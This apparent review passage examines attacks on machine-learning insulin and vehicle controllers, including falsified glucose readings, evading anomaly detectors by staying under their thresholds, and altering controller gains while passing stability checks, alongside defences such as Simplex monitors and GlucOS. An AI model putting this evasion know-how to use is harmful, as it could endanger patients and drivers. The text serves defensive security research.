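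About 2% of attempts worked when the program could alter one input, and fewer than 1% worked when it could alter two. The one-input rate may be higher because most of those tests allowed larger changes. When the program could alter all 74 inputs, every attempt succeeded. The low percentages are not very reassuring, because someone with a copy of the model can try every combination in advance and use only those that work. Kashyap and colleagues needed less than 17 seconds to search the pairs of inputs.

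That copy is hard to get because the attacker must know the network's internal weights, which Kashyap and colleagues accept are often hidden in safety-critical systems. They also tested single dose predictions without a simulated patient, so they didn't measure the effect on glucose. Their paper gives insulin doses in mg/dL, a unit for glucose, which makes it hard to tell how dangerous the changes were. The more lasting lesson is that an upper limit on each dose doesn't prevent a long run of doses just below it.

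*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan et al., 2024) describes an attack that does not require knowledge of the model's internals. The target was a neural network that predicts glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and the tests used eight weeks of recorded data from each of six people with type 1 diabetes. The attacker could alter only the CGM values but could read other information from the person's phone, such as meals and insulin doses. In some tests, the attack made the network predict high glucose every time it was tried on a normal or low level.

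Most of this result may be due to the altered readings rather than a flaw in the neural network. The researchers required the altered readings to be in the high range, and almost any sensible predictor would forecast high glucose from high readings, whether or not it used machine learning. The result is better evidence that dosing software depends on accurate measurements than that neural networks have a special weakness. Elnawawy and colleagues infer that the prediction could cause a fatal overdose, but they didn't calculate a dose or simulate its effects.

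### What followed the early attacks

The same research group has since focused on how false data could reach real products. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of 15 medical devices with machine learning were open to false data injection. They matched each device's connections and accessories to known vulnerabilities but did not attack the devices, so the result is better read as a list of places to test than as a 73% success rate.

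One of the 15 devices, d-Nav, uses machine learning to predict insulin doses, unlike the automated insulin systems on the market. The group's 2024 paper listed d-Nav's method as a combination of neural networks, while the 2025 paper listed it as reinforcement learning. The two labels can overlap, but the change suggests that it is hard for outsiders to find out which methods a product uses. That makes it harder to design an attack and to check the product's safety independently.

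Manufacturers have not always done those checks themselves. Mitra and colleagues reviewed the summaries that companies submit to the FDA for devices that use machine learning. For more than 65% of the devices, the summary either gave no information on how the company had assessed security risks or described an inadequate method. The summaries have mentioned security more often in recent years.

Drug-dosing systems are harder to protect when their parts come from several companies. The FDA has separate categories for pumps, glucose sensors and controllers that can work with other makers' products, and five of the seven insulin systems that Mitra and colleagues list contain such parts. Patients benefit from the choice, but as Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMD*, patients or clinics often connect the parts after purchase, so the maker of the dosing software can't know in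 advance which sensor will supply its readings.

Hallajiyan and colleagues built a tool to help find such attacks during device design. It reads a device's documents, looks up known vulnerabilities in everything the device might connect to, and uses a language model to work out how an attacker could reach the dosing or diagnostic model. In tests on five FDA-cleared devices, including d-Nav, 63.2% of the vulnerabilities it retrieved were relevant, so an analyst would have to discard more than a third. The researchers reported 95.3% accuracy for the resulting attack scenarios, as scored by another language model. This scoring is a reasonable way to screen a long list, but it doesn't show that any of the scenarios would work on a real device.

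### Wrong readings harm people without an attacker

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could report falsely low glucose levels. The company had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the problem. It traced the cause to one production line and said it had fixed the problem.

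The FDA has since published a higher figure. According to its *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026. In February the FDA classified the recall as Class I.

Falsely low readings, the opposite of those in the Imperial and Nanyang experiment, can lead people to skip insulin or eat carbohydrate they don't need, which raises their real glucose. Bird and colleagues say the faulty sensors caused high glucose that went undetected for days. The people using them had a strong reason to notice the problem, but many still relied on the readings. Relying on them was reasonable, because the FDA describes these sensors as a replacement for blood tests in most treatment decisions.

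The recall is strong evidence that wrong readings can injure people, but weaker evidence about automated dosing. The harmful decisions the FDA lists, such as skipping a dose, are ones people make themselves, and the reports don't separate people with automated pumps from people who inject. An automatic controller would make the same kind of mistake faster, and might make it more consistently, because it doesn't check whether a reading fits how the person feels.

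The reports also do not give a reliable injury rate. The US recall covered about 3 million sensors, roughly half of them already used or expired, and Abbott knew of 57 severe events in the country. That is about one for every 26,000 used or expired sensors. The rate among the faulty sensors must be higher, because many in the batch probably worked properly and some injuries go unreported. But some of the reported events may have had other causes.

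Abbott had recalled Libre 3 sensors before. According to the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor Recall*, a small number gave falsely high readings in 2024, the same direction of error as in the experiment. The FDA recorded two injuries and no deaths. Far fewer sensors seem to have been faulty than in the later recall, so the small total doesn't mean that falsely high readings are safer than falsely low ones.

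Faults elsewhere in the loop also injure people. The FDA has linked 1,248 serious injuries to a malfunction in the Tandem Mobi insulin pump (Ticong, 2026, *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall*). Mitra and colleagues cite a study of medical devices with machine learning in which more than 80% of reported adverse events involved missing or wrong input data. An attacker who falsifies a reading therefore exploits a kind of failure that these devices already handle badly when it happens by accident.

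At least one recent recall does involve security. On 2 December 2026, the FDA listed a Class I recall of the app for Lingo, another Abbott glucose sensor, according to Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (2026). One reason is a "security vulnerability issue", and the other is that sensors can lose their connection to the app and fail to reconnect. The notice doesn't describe the vulnerability or link it to the Imperial and Nanyang experiment.

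### Hospital infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs such as painkillers, sedatives and insulin into a vein. A nurse or doctor usually sets the rate, and the pump keeps to it without measuring how the patient responds. A false measurement therefore can't change the dose directly. The nearest equivalent to the attacks on insulin controllers is changing a setting, such as the rate or drug concentration.

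False measurements can affect the dose by misleading staff. If a bedside monitor shows the wrong blood pressure, a nurse may change the rate of a drug that controls it. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) describes two aims for an attacker who can alter the data from such monitors. One is to keep the readings from crossing the alarm threshold during a real emergency. The other is to set off so many false alarms that staff stop trusting the system, which could delay their response to a later emergency.

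Mitra and colleagues cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities across more than 966 medical products from 117 companies. Exploits for 160 of the vulnerabilities were publicly available. The study attributes 292 vulnerabilities to a group that includes scanners, patient monitors and infusion pumps. This is thin evidence about infusion pumps, because the total includes the other equipment and many vulnerabilities expose data or stop a device working without letting anyone change a dose.

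### Closed-loop anaesthesia and clinical supervision

Closed-loop anaesthesia resembles automated insulin delivery much more closely. A sensor estimates how deeply unconscious the patient is, often from the brain's electrical activity, and a controller adjusts the flow of anaesthetic. If a false signal makes the patient seem close to waking, the controller gives more anaesthetic, which can dangerously lower blood pressure. If it makes the patient seem too deeply unconscious, the controller gives less, and the patient might wake during surgery.

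The attack works the same way on intravenous anaesthetics as on insulin, but the numerical results for insulin do not apply. Intravenous anaesthetics act within minutes, so an overdose takes effect sooner than excess insulin delivered under the skin, and there is less time to correct it. Patients also need different amounts of the drug, which makes an unusual dose hard to recognise as an error.

The biggest difference between automated anaesthesia and an insulin pump is that an anaesthetist is in the room. If the controller gives too much of the drug, the anaesthetist can stop it, support the patient's breathing and treat the low blood pressure, whereas a person asleep at home with an insulin pump may have nobody to help. The anaesthetist also has separate measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, which will often conflict with false data from the brain sensor. This protection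 is weaker if the monitors share a network that the attacker has entered. An unconscious patient also can't report feeling unwell.

Elnawawy and colleagues explain why even experts may miss a wrong output. Two patients with the same condition can have very different measurements, so an odd value may look like ordinary variation. In an emergency or a rare procedure, staff may know little about what is normal for that patient, or have no time to check. The researchers still expect errors to be harder to detect at home, and note that hospitals can usually spend more on security than patients.

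How much supervision helps also depends on how many patients each person watches. An anaesthetist normally stays with one patient throughout an operation, but a nurse on a busy ward may be responsible for several pumps and might not notice a changed rate until the next scheduled check.

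## Why added software controls can fail

Engineers often protect a finished system by adding software around it. A filter discards implausible measurements, an alarm warns a person, and an anomaly detector flags data that differs from what it has learned is normal. Niu and Lam reviewed 76 papers on attacking and defending insulin systems and found that the number of proposed defences had risen markedly over the previous five years.

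Added software controls may not make an unsafe design safe. Leveson (2017) argued in *The Therac-25* that developers can't assure safety at the end of development if they didn't build it in from the start. She was writing about accidents, but her argument is stronger for attacks, because an attacker can search for the cases that an added control misses.

### Checks that use the same false data

An added check will miss some share of the attacks that deceive the controller. The check's performance in ordinary use is a reliable guide to that share only if the things that deceive the controller don't also deceive the check. When both read the same falsified sensor, the check can miss nearly all of the attacks. In the OpenPilot simulations of false distances, emergency braking missed none of these attacks when it had its own distance data and about 81% when it used the same data as the controller.

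Adding a second, different dosing algorithm protects a patient against a mistake in either one, but if both use the same false glucose reading, they will probably calculate the same harmful dose. A filter that limits how fast glucose readings can change has a similar weakness. It compares each reading with earlier ones, so it helps little once those are false too.

A second sensor is better, though it may fail for the same reason as the first. For example, two glucose sensors from the production line that led to Abbott's 2025 recall could both have reported falsely low glucose.

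### Harmful readings that look normal

An anomaly detector gives each new measurement x a score a(x) for how unusual it is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold τ. The score doesn't measure how harmful the reading is. A glucose reading of 200 mg/dL is ordinary after a meal, so it can get a low score even when the true level is 90 and acting on the reading could be very dangerous.

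Setting the threshold is hard because people with diabetes often have unusual readings. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) applied two standard outlier tests to recordings from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, none of whom was under attack. On average, one test flagged 11.9% of the data and the other flagged 3.2%. For one person, the stricter test flagged 19.3%.

The researchers then trained a detector on all 12 patients and simulated an attack that raised their glucose readings. The detector missed many false readings for a patient whose glucose was often above 130 mg/dL anyway, but did better for a patient whose glucose was usually normal. This suggests that people whose diabetes is hardest to control may get the least protection, although 12 patients are too few to be sure.

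Detectors can catch more false readings by comparing several signals, because a heart rate that looks plausible alone may not fit the patient's blood pressure. But the attacker in *ROAST* can read the other data on the patient's phone and choose false values that match it.

People's behaviour also makes "normal" hard to define. In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) point out that an insulin system can enter untested conditions when its user departs from the instructions, for instance by eating without announcing the meal. They built a detector for unannounced meals that converts glucose and insulin records into images and classifies them, but their data covered only 55 snacks eaten by five people.

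Even a perfect detector of this kind couldn't determine how the controller should respond to something unusual. Glucose that rises with no matching insulin dose might mean that the user forgot to announce a meal, and Ngabonziza and colleagues note that a fault in the pump or controller can have the same effect. A falsified reading could look similar. The user needs insulin after a forgotten meal announcement and a working pump after a pump fault, but extra insulin in response to a falsified reading could be lethal.

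### ROAST and the attacker who ignores the detector

*ROAST* is mainly an attempt to train better detectors. The relevant measures are recall, the share of false readings that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Elnawawy and colleagues suspected that a detector trained on every patient's data learns too wide a range of normal readings, so false readings can fall within it. They simulated attacks on each patient, grouped the patients by how strongly the attack affected them, and trained detectors only on the less affected group. In the diabetes data, that group was three of the 12 patients. They also added simulated attacks on those three to the training data, because a detector trained only on very regular data might raise too many false alarms.

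They tested this on models that predict glucose, death in hospital and sepsis. Recall rose by an average of 16.2% in the black-box setting, where the attacker has limited knowledge of the prediction model, and by 3.93% in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the model completely.

These are relative increases, and the larger one depends heavily on a single result. One detector's recall on the mortality data rose by 89.8%, while recall for the other eight combinations of detector and dataset rose by an average of about 7%. Across all attacks and detectors, recall for the more strongly affected patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71. That is a real improvement, especially since the researchers had left those patients out of the training data, but the detectors still missed 29% of the false readings. Against one of the stronger attacks, *ROAST* had a recall of 0.62, slightly below the 0.65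 of a detector trained on data from all the patients with simulated attacks added.

The larger limitation is what the simulated attacker knew. "White-box" sounds like the worst case, but it describes only the attacker's knowledge of the prediction model. In both settings, the attacker didn't know that a detector existed. If h(x′) is the harm that a false reading x′ would cause, this attacker simply looks for the reading with the largest h(x′). An attacker who knows about the detector has a different problem:

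make h(x′) as large as possible, subject to a(x′) ≤ τ

An attacker trying to avoid the detector rules out every reading it would catch, then picks the most harmful one that remains. The detector could therefore catch 99% of the readings sent by attackers who ignore it and almost none of those sent by attackers who try to avoid it, so recall measured on the first group is weak evidence about the second.

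Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could reduce its recall, and they leave testing this to future work. It is safer to assume that attackers will find out about the detector, and to test it against attackers who adapt to it, because even if manufacturers try to keep it secret, an attacker can buy the same device and observe what triggers its alarms. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed found that hard-to-detect attacks are a practical concern for vehicles too.

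### A stable controller can still be unsafe

A check can also work as intended but test the wrong thing. Control engineers want a controller to be stable, which means errors eventually die away. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Stable but Unsafe*, proved that someone can alter a controller's settings to make it dangerous while keeping it stable.

In the designs studied, an AI agent updates the controller's gains while the machine is running. Gains are the numbers that set how strongly a controller responds to each error. The controller confirms that new gains keep the system stable before using them.

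With only one variable, this test is reassuring, because the error in a stable system shrinks at every step. With two variables, one error can feed another. Let y be the error in a car's heading and x its distance in metres from the centre of the lane, and suppose that

y(k+1) = 0.9 y(k)

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + 0.5 y(k)

The car starts in the centre of its lane with a heading error of 1. The system is stable, so both errors eventually disappear, but x climbs to 1.9 metres in the first nine steps. A car with less than a metre to spare on each side would have left its lane by then. If the 0.5 were 5, x would reach 19 metres, and the stability test would still give the same result because it depends only on the two 0.9s.

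Eslami and Yu found a much larger effect in a simulated vehicle with four variables. With the original gains, a disturbance could grow to about three times its starting size before dying away. The altered gains passed the stability test, but with them a disturbance could grow to 244 times its starting size, peaking one second after the change. In another simulation, they changed the gains gradually, and each change passed the test for more than two minutes before the system became unstable.

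The figure of 244 combines sideways speed, rotation, lane position and roll, rather than measuring distance. A real car's steering would reach its physical limits long before the figure got that high. Eslami and Yu infer that the vehicle could leave its lane, but they didn't simulate traffic or a collision. Their general result is still convincing because it is mathematical. It also makes sense for other machines. For example, an insulin controller is still stable if it lets glucose fall to 40 mg/dL and then returns it to target.

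Many monitors would miss an attack that alters the controller's gains. They compare a vehicle's measurements with the predictions of a mathematical model that receives the same commands as the vehicle, and raise an alarm if the two differ. Altered gains produce bad commands, but the vehicle and the model both respond to them, so the measurements still match the predictions.

Authentication would stop an attacker from replacing the gains on their way to the controller. It wouldn't help if the attacker misled the AI agent into choosing bad gains, because the agent would then send them as a genuine update. Eslami and Yu suggest checking stability and also measuring the largest temporary swing that new gains could cause, but they describe this as a preliminary idea.

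### When the check shares a computer with the controller

An attacker who takes over a computer may be able to switch off any check that runs on it. This is a particular concern for insulin systems whose controller runs on a phone. Niu and Lam warn that an attacker could disable the alerts on the screen, or trigger false ones until the user turns them off.

Moving the detector to another computer may not be enough to protect the patient. In the system that *ROAST* assumes, the detector runs in the cloud, but the glucose readings reach it through the patient's phone. The phone also receives the detector's prediction and calculates the insulin dose. An attacker with full control of the phone could send the detector true readings while using false ones to calculate the dose. Running the detector inside the pump would avoid this, but wearable devices have little power and memory for demanding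 security software.

### What Therac-25 lost

The Therac-25 accidents, which involved no attacker, show how much safety can depend on a check outside the main computer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, some of them fatal, that this cancer radiation machine gave between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with an electron beam or convert the beam into X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, with a metal filter in its path that absorbed much of the radiation. The strong beam would be extremely dangerous if the filter was out of place. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for each type of treatment, and one computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

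The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented unsafe operation. In the next model, the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of these with software checks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

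In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software had already begun setting up the beam and registered only part of the correction. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the screen showed the treatment as verified. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations of the accident produced doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

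The dose display also misled the operator. According to Leveson and Turner, it showed 6 units delivered out of 202, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose. She thought the patient had received too little and pressed the key to continue. He died five months later. The same fault killed a second patient treated there in April.

The Therac-20 had the same software bug that killed people on the Therac-25, but there it was only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other ways, but the Therac-20 had protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on when the bug occurred. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that the machine's fuses and circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students were learning to use it. The students made many typing errors, and some of their corrections triggered the bug.

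After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant advised AECL to add an independent device to confirm the turntable's position, and a Canadian regulator asked for one that November. AECL didn't install one before the Tyler accidents. It might not have prevented them, because the turntable was in the right place for electron treatment and the beam settings were wrong. A circuit that measured the radiation directly would have been more likely to prevent them. In February 1987, AECL announced a circuit that stopped the beam after a single unsafe pulse (Leveson and Turner).

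AECL first responded to the Hamilton overdose by improving the position switches and the software that read them. It told hospitals that these changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it had never confirmed the cause of the accident. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a strange burn that December, staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that claim, so the added control probably left the patient less protected.

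### Three false alarms a day

Many added controls end with a warning to a person, so they work only if that person takes the warning seriously. A glucose monitor that sends a reading every five minutes sends 288 a day. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine readings, the user gets

288 × 0.01 = 2.88

false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. About one of them would come each night while the user was asleep.

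Nearly all of the alarms would be false if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker has falsified one reading in a million, and the detector catches 90% of those. The share of alarms that are real is then

(0.000001 × 0.9) / (0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.999999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00009

Only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real, and a user would wait more than ten years on average for a real one. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the detector caught every attack, only one alarm in 10,000 would be real. To reduce false alarms to one a month, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.012% of genuine readings.

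The precision figures in *ROAST* may overstate precision in daily life, where attacks are much rarer than in test data. In the white-box test, one detector's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so most of its alarms were false even though the researchers had added attacks to the data. Another detector's precision stayed above 0.99, so precision depends heavily on the choice of detector.

Waiting for three suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms less than it would if errors were independent, because real errors come in runs. A person who sleeps on a glucose sensor, for example, may disturb many readings in succession. With independent errors, a 1% false-alarm rate would fall to one in a million, or about one false alarm every ten years. Waiting also delays the warning by ten minutes and lowers recall. A detector that catches 71% of false readings independently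 would flag all of the first three only 36% of the time, though it would have further chances if the attack continued.

A detector in a car needs an even lower false-alarm rate. If it checks the car's sensors ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million would still produce an alarm about every 28 hours of driving. If the car responds by braking, the false alarm itself could cause a crash.

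Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter, or at least have changed their emphasis. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, an early version of the *ROAST* work, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) gave priority to catching attacks because a missed attack can kill, while a false alarm mostly makes the system less available. That priority is right for any single reading, but over months false alarms can cause missed attacks because people stop responding. The later *ROAST* paper cites hospital research that links false alarms to slower responses to real ones.

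An operator involved in a Therac-25 overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety (Leveson and Turner). One clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator had also been taught in training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. The error messages gave little useful information. In Tyler, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. On the day of the first accident there, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

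Blaming operators for this would be unfair, and Leveson thinks relying on them to catch a machine's errors is unrealistic, especially when the machine provides no way to do so. Someone using an insulin system is often in a weaker position than a trained operator. In the system *ROAST* describes, the patient may review a flagged reading and can approve the dose before the pump delivers it. But the attacker has chosen a plausible reading, and a patient who is busy or half asleep has little reason to reject it.

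### What software controls can do, and why fixed limits are crude

Engineers still have reason to include software controls. The Therac-25 software seems to have had no check for a mismatch between the turntable and the beam settings. A simple check might have prevented both deaths in Tyler, as long as the same bug didn't affect it. Leveson and Turner say that engineers can build protection against software errors into the software, and Leveson wants it in both the software and the wider system. She complains that engineers trust software enough to remove the hardware protection, or to let software control the hardware backups that remain.

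Software controls also catch ordinary faults, which are much more common than attacks, and they make attacks harder. Authentication blocks forged radio commands. Even a detector that an attacker can evade forces the attacker to use less extreme readings, which usually makes the error in each dose smaller and gives people more time to notice. This helps least for patients whose readings normally vary widely.

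Hardware limits have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The Therac-20's circuits worked whatever the software did, but they protected patients by shutting the machine down, sometimes several times a week. Shutdowns were acceptable for radiation treatment, which can usually wait, but they would be a poor way to protect a person who needs insulin all night or a car in the fast lane of a freeway.

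A limit fixed in a circuit also can't adjust to the situation. For an insulin pump, the safe limit depends on whether the person has eaten. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 45 mg/dL, and a large meal calls for six units. A pump with a limit below six units can't cover that meal in one dose. A pump that allows six units can also deliver them when the person hasn't eaten, lowering glucose by as much as 270 mg/dL, which is enough to kill.

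Simple hardware works best for preventing conditions that are never safe, such as a full-strength X-ray beam with no filter in its path. Insulin dosing and driving have fewer such conditions. Six units of insulin or an emergency stop may be right at one moment and lethal at another, so a monitor checking these commands needs some trustworthy information about the person or the road.

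## Limiting what the AI can command

One way to build such a monitor is to let an AI model propose each action and have a much simpler program accept, reduce or replace it. Engineers call the simpler program the trusted core, because the safety guarantee holds only if it works correctly. Unlike an anomaly detector, which looks for unusual data, the trusted core checks whether a command would be dangerous. In principle, the system stays safe even if the AI model is badly trained or controlled by an attacker.

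### The Simplex architecture

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), this design comes from the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

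Sorting a list is a simple example. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to prove correct. A short program can check that the output has the same items in the right order. If the check fails, a slow method that engineers have proved correct can sort the list instead. The user always gets a sorted list, usually quickly.

A car or an insulin pump can't try again after a bad command, so the check has to come before the machine acts. Simplex uses three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller can always bring the machine back without an accident, and let F(x, u) be the state that follows when the machine is in state x and carries out command u. The monitor allows the command only if

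F(x, u) is in R

A machine that starts in R therefore never leaves it. Either the AI's command keeps it there, or the safe controller takes over while the machine can still recover. This argument requires no assumptions about the AI, but it does require the monitor to have the correct value of x. If an attacker gets the monitor to use a false state x′, the monitor checks whether F(x′, u) is in R, which can be true even when F(x, u) is outside R.

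Working out R is usually the hardest part. If the estimate is too large, the monitor will switch too late, and if it is too small, the monitor will keep interrupting the AI unnecessarily. For a balancing pendulum, Nesti and colleagues could use the equations of motion to calculate a region guaranteed to lie inside R. They had no such equations for the situations a wheeled rover might meet, so they suggested simpler limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. Their monitor dealt with the learned controller's unsafe behaviour in both machines. Researchers are still looking for better ways to calculate these regions, for example in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

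The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control once the machine is safe and stable. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth can make a machine unstable, so designers often add a margin or a delay before the AI takes over again.

### How GlucOS limits a dosing model

The insulin system GlucOS applies this idea to a neural network that predicts meals. Venugopalan and colleagues observed that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, because food largely determines how much a person needs. A good prediction only means that the insulin arrives earlier. The trusted core therefore only has to limit how much insulin the network can deliver in advance, without checking whether a prediction is right.

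Every five minutes, two models calculate a dose. The neural network tries to anticipate future glucose. The safe model is a PID controller that uses only the current readings and the insulin on board. The trusted core then adds up the differences between the two over the past three hours:

D = Σ (network's dose − safe model's dose)

and keeps D at or below three hours of background insulin, the steady supply that a person needs even without eating. For someone who needs 0.8 units an hour, the allowance is

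3 × 0.8 = 2.4 units

Suppose the network is already 2 units ahead of the safe model and now proposes a dose 0.7 units larger than the safe model's. The core cuts the extra 0.7 units to 0.4. If the person then eats, the safe model's doses rise to cover the meal, D falls, and the network can again dose ahead of the safe model. If no meal comes, the body's background glucose production should use up the early insulin over about three hours.

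The allowance could still cause harm. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 45 mg/dL, 2.4 units with nothing to offset them could lower it by as much as 108 mg/dL. The real fall should be smaller because the insulin acts slowly and the body keeps producing glucose, but Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction might cause low glucose. The three-hour window also moves forward, so a malicious network could use the allowance repeatedly. Even if the safe model's dose were zero, the network could deliver 2.4 units every three hours, the person's normal background supply. That could be dangerous during a long run, when the person may need much less.

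GlucOS also checks the pump driver, the software that turns doses into pump messages. The driver has about 14,500 lines of code, and Venugopalan and colleagues assume that it could be malicious. The core compares the doses it ordered with the driver's dosing messages. If the driver sends a three-unit dose twice, the core blocks the second one and switches the system to manual mode.

The other check compares changes in the person's glucose with the changes the core's own calculations predict. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the core stops insulin delivery. If this lasts more than two hours, the core alerts the user and switches to manual mode. This check can catch a sudden change in the body, such as the effect of exercise. It probably wouldn't catch a falsely high reading, because glucose would seem to be rising.

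### What Venugopalan and colleagues proved and tested

The core's main dosing function has 25 lines of code. The equivalent function in OpenAPS, the open-source controller from the Imperial College and Nanyang experiment, has 1,192 lines and 63 inputs and settings. The whole trusted core is much larger, at about 5,100 lines, partly because Venugopalan and colleagues moved the low-glucose alerts into it after one participant couldn't receive them while canoeing without an internet connection.

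The researchers proved the most important functions correct and found nine bugs in the process. All nine were outside the core dosing algorithms, in parts such as user settings that seemed less critical but affected the algorithms in subtle ways. The researchers proved a version of the code written in one programming language, then translated it by hand into the language the app uses, so the app could still contain translation errors. They also proved that the check on unexpected glucose changes works for the person's real glucose, provided that the sensor's errors stay within the manufacturer's limits. That proof doesn't cover an attacker who falsifies readings beyond those limits.

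They then simulated 21 patients to see how much the limit would worsen treatment when the network worked properly. The figures are the average share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| What controlled the dose | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 88.25% | 81.98% | 77.31% |
| Network without the limit | 93.49% | 85.23% | 86.6% |
| Network with the limit | 92.88% | 82.38% | 85.42% |

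Adults and children kept most of the network's benefit, but adolescents lost nearly all of it, which suggests that a single rule for the allowance doesn't suit everyone.

To simulate an attack, the researchers made the network order ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the virtual patients spent all their time with low glucose, which would have killed them. With the limit, they spent 78.22% of their time in the target range. Venugopalan and colleagues don't report how much of the remaining 21.78% was low glucose, although their stated goal was to keep time with low glucose below 4%. The remainder could be mostly high glucose, which is much less urgent, or it could include dangerous lows. The attack was also crude, and a smarter attacker might save the allowance for a moment when the person was already close to low glucose.

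The researchers attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the pump's driver to add, drop and change commands. The core detected every change and raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by a person.

Seven people with type 1 diabetes used GlucOS, but only one, whom the researchers call Bob, used it for dosing. In the reported week with the neural network in use, Bob spent 97.2% of the time in the target range, compared with 96.3% before, and had no low glucose. The core used the safe model's command 27.1% of the time and the network's 39.9% of the time, and the two models agreed the rest of the time. Over 90 days, the check on unexpected glucose changes found a mismatch 9% of the time, but never for long enough to switch the system to manual mode.

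The other six people used only GlucOS's early warnings of low glucose. Over two months, their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and all six improved. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could come from taking part in a study. The deployment is evidence that GlucOS is usable, but it didn't test the system's security because nobody attacked it.

GlucOS's threat model excludes tampered CGMs and pump hardware, and its limit protects the patient from a bad model only when the glucose readings are accurate. If a reading is 90 mg/dL too high and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, the safe model's dose will be two units too high. If the network's dose is too high by the same amount, the difference D is zero and the whole allowance is still available.

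### Monitors that judge a dose in context

GlucOS compares one dose with another, but a monitor can instead use rules about when a dose is dangerous. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) presents twelve such rules. One forbids an increase in insulin when glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is high and rising. The same increase might be appropriate after a meal.

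The rules need numerical thresholds, such as how much insulin on board counts as "high". The researchers found these by simulating faults and attacks and adjusting the thresholds for each patient. For three patients they looked at closely, thresholds learned from other people missed 21% to 28% of dangerous situations, while personal thresholds missed at most 2%.

Across 20 virtual patients, the monitor prevented 54% of the hazards that occurred without it and introduced eight new ones. A decision-tree monitor, which learned from data without the medical rules, prevented 40.3% and introduced 227. Both monitors used the same crude response, stopping insulin if they predicted low glucose and giving a fixed maximum dose if they predicted high glucose. Zhou and colleagues point out that the system had only an insulin pump, so no monitor could counteract insulin already in the body.

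In *KnowSafe*, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the response. KnowSafe uses a neural network to forecast glucose up to two hours ahead. If the forecast leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, a planning algorithm searches for a gradual path back to the target, and a second network chooses doses to follow that path. The researchers trained both networks to follow medical rules. They then reran 6,545 simulations that had become hazardous without a monitor.

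| Monitor | Kept in range or brought back to target | Glucose below 70 mg/dL | Glucose below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Neural networks without medical rules | 52.7% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| Medical rules alone | 50.9% | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| Mathematical model of the patient | 21.1% | 56.3% | 10.9% |
| A single network that replaces the dose | 85.4% | 7.0% | 0.6% |

The single network did nearly as well as KnowSafe in runs where something was wrong. In runs where nothing was wrong, it intervened in 96.9% and caused a new hazard in 21.3%, while KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% and caused no new hazards.

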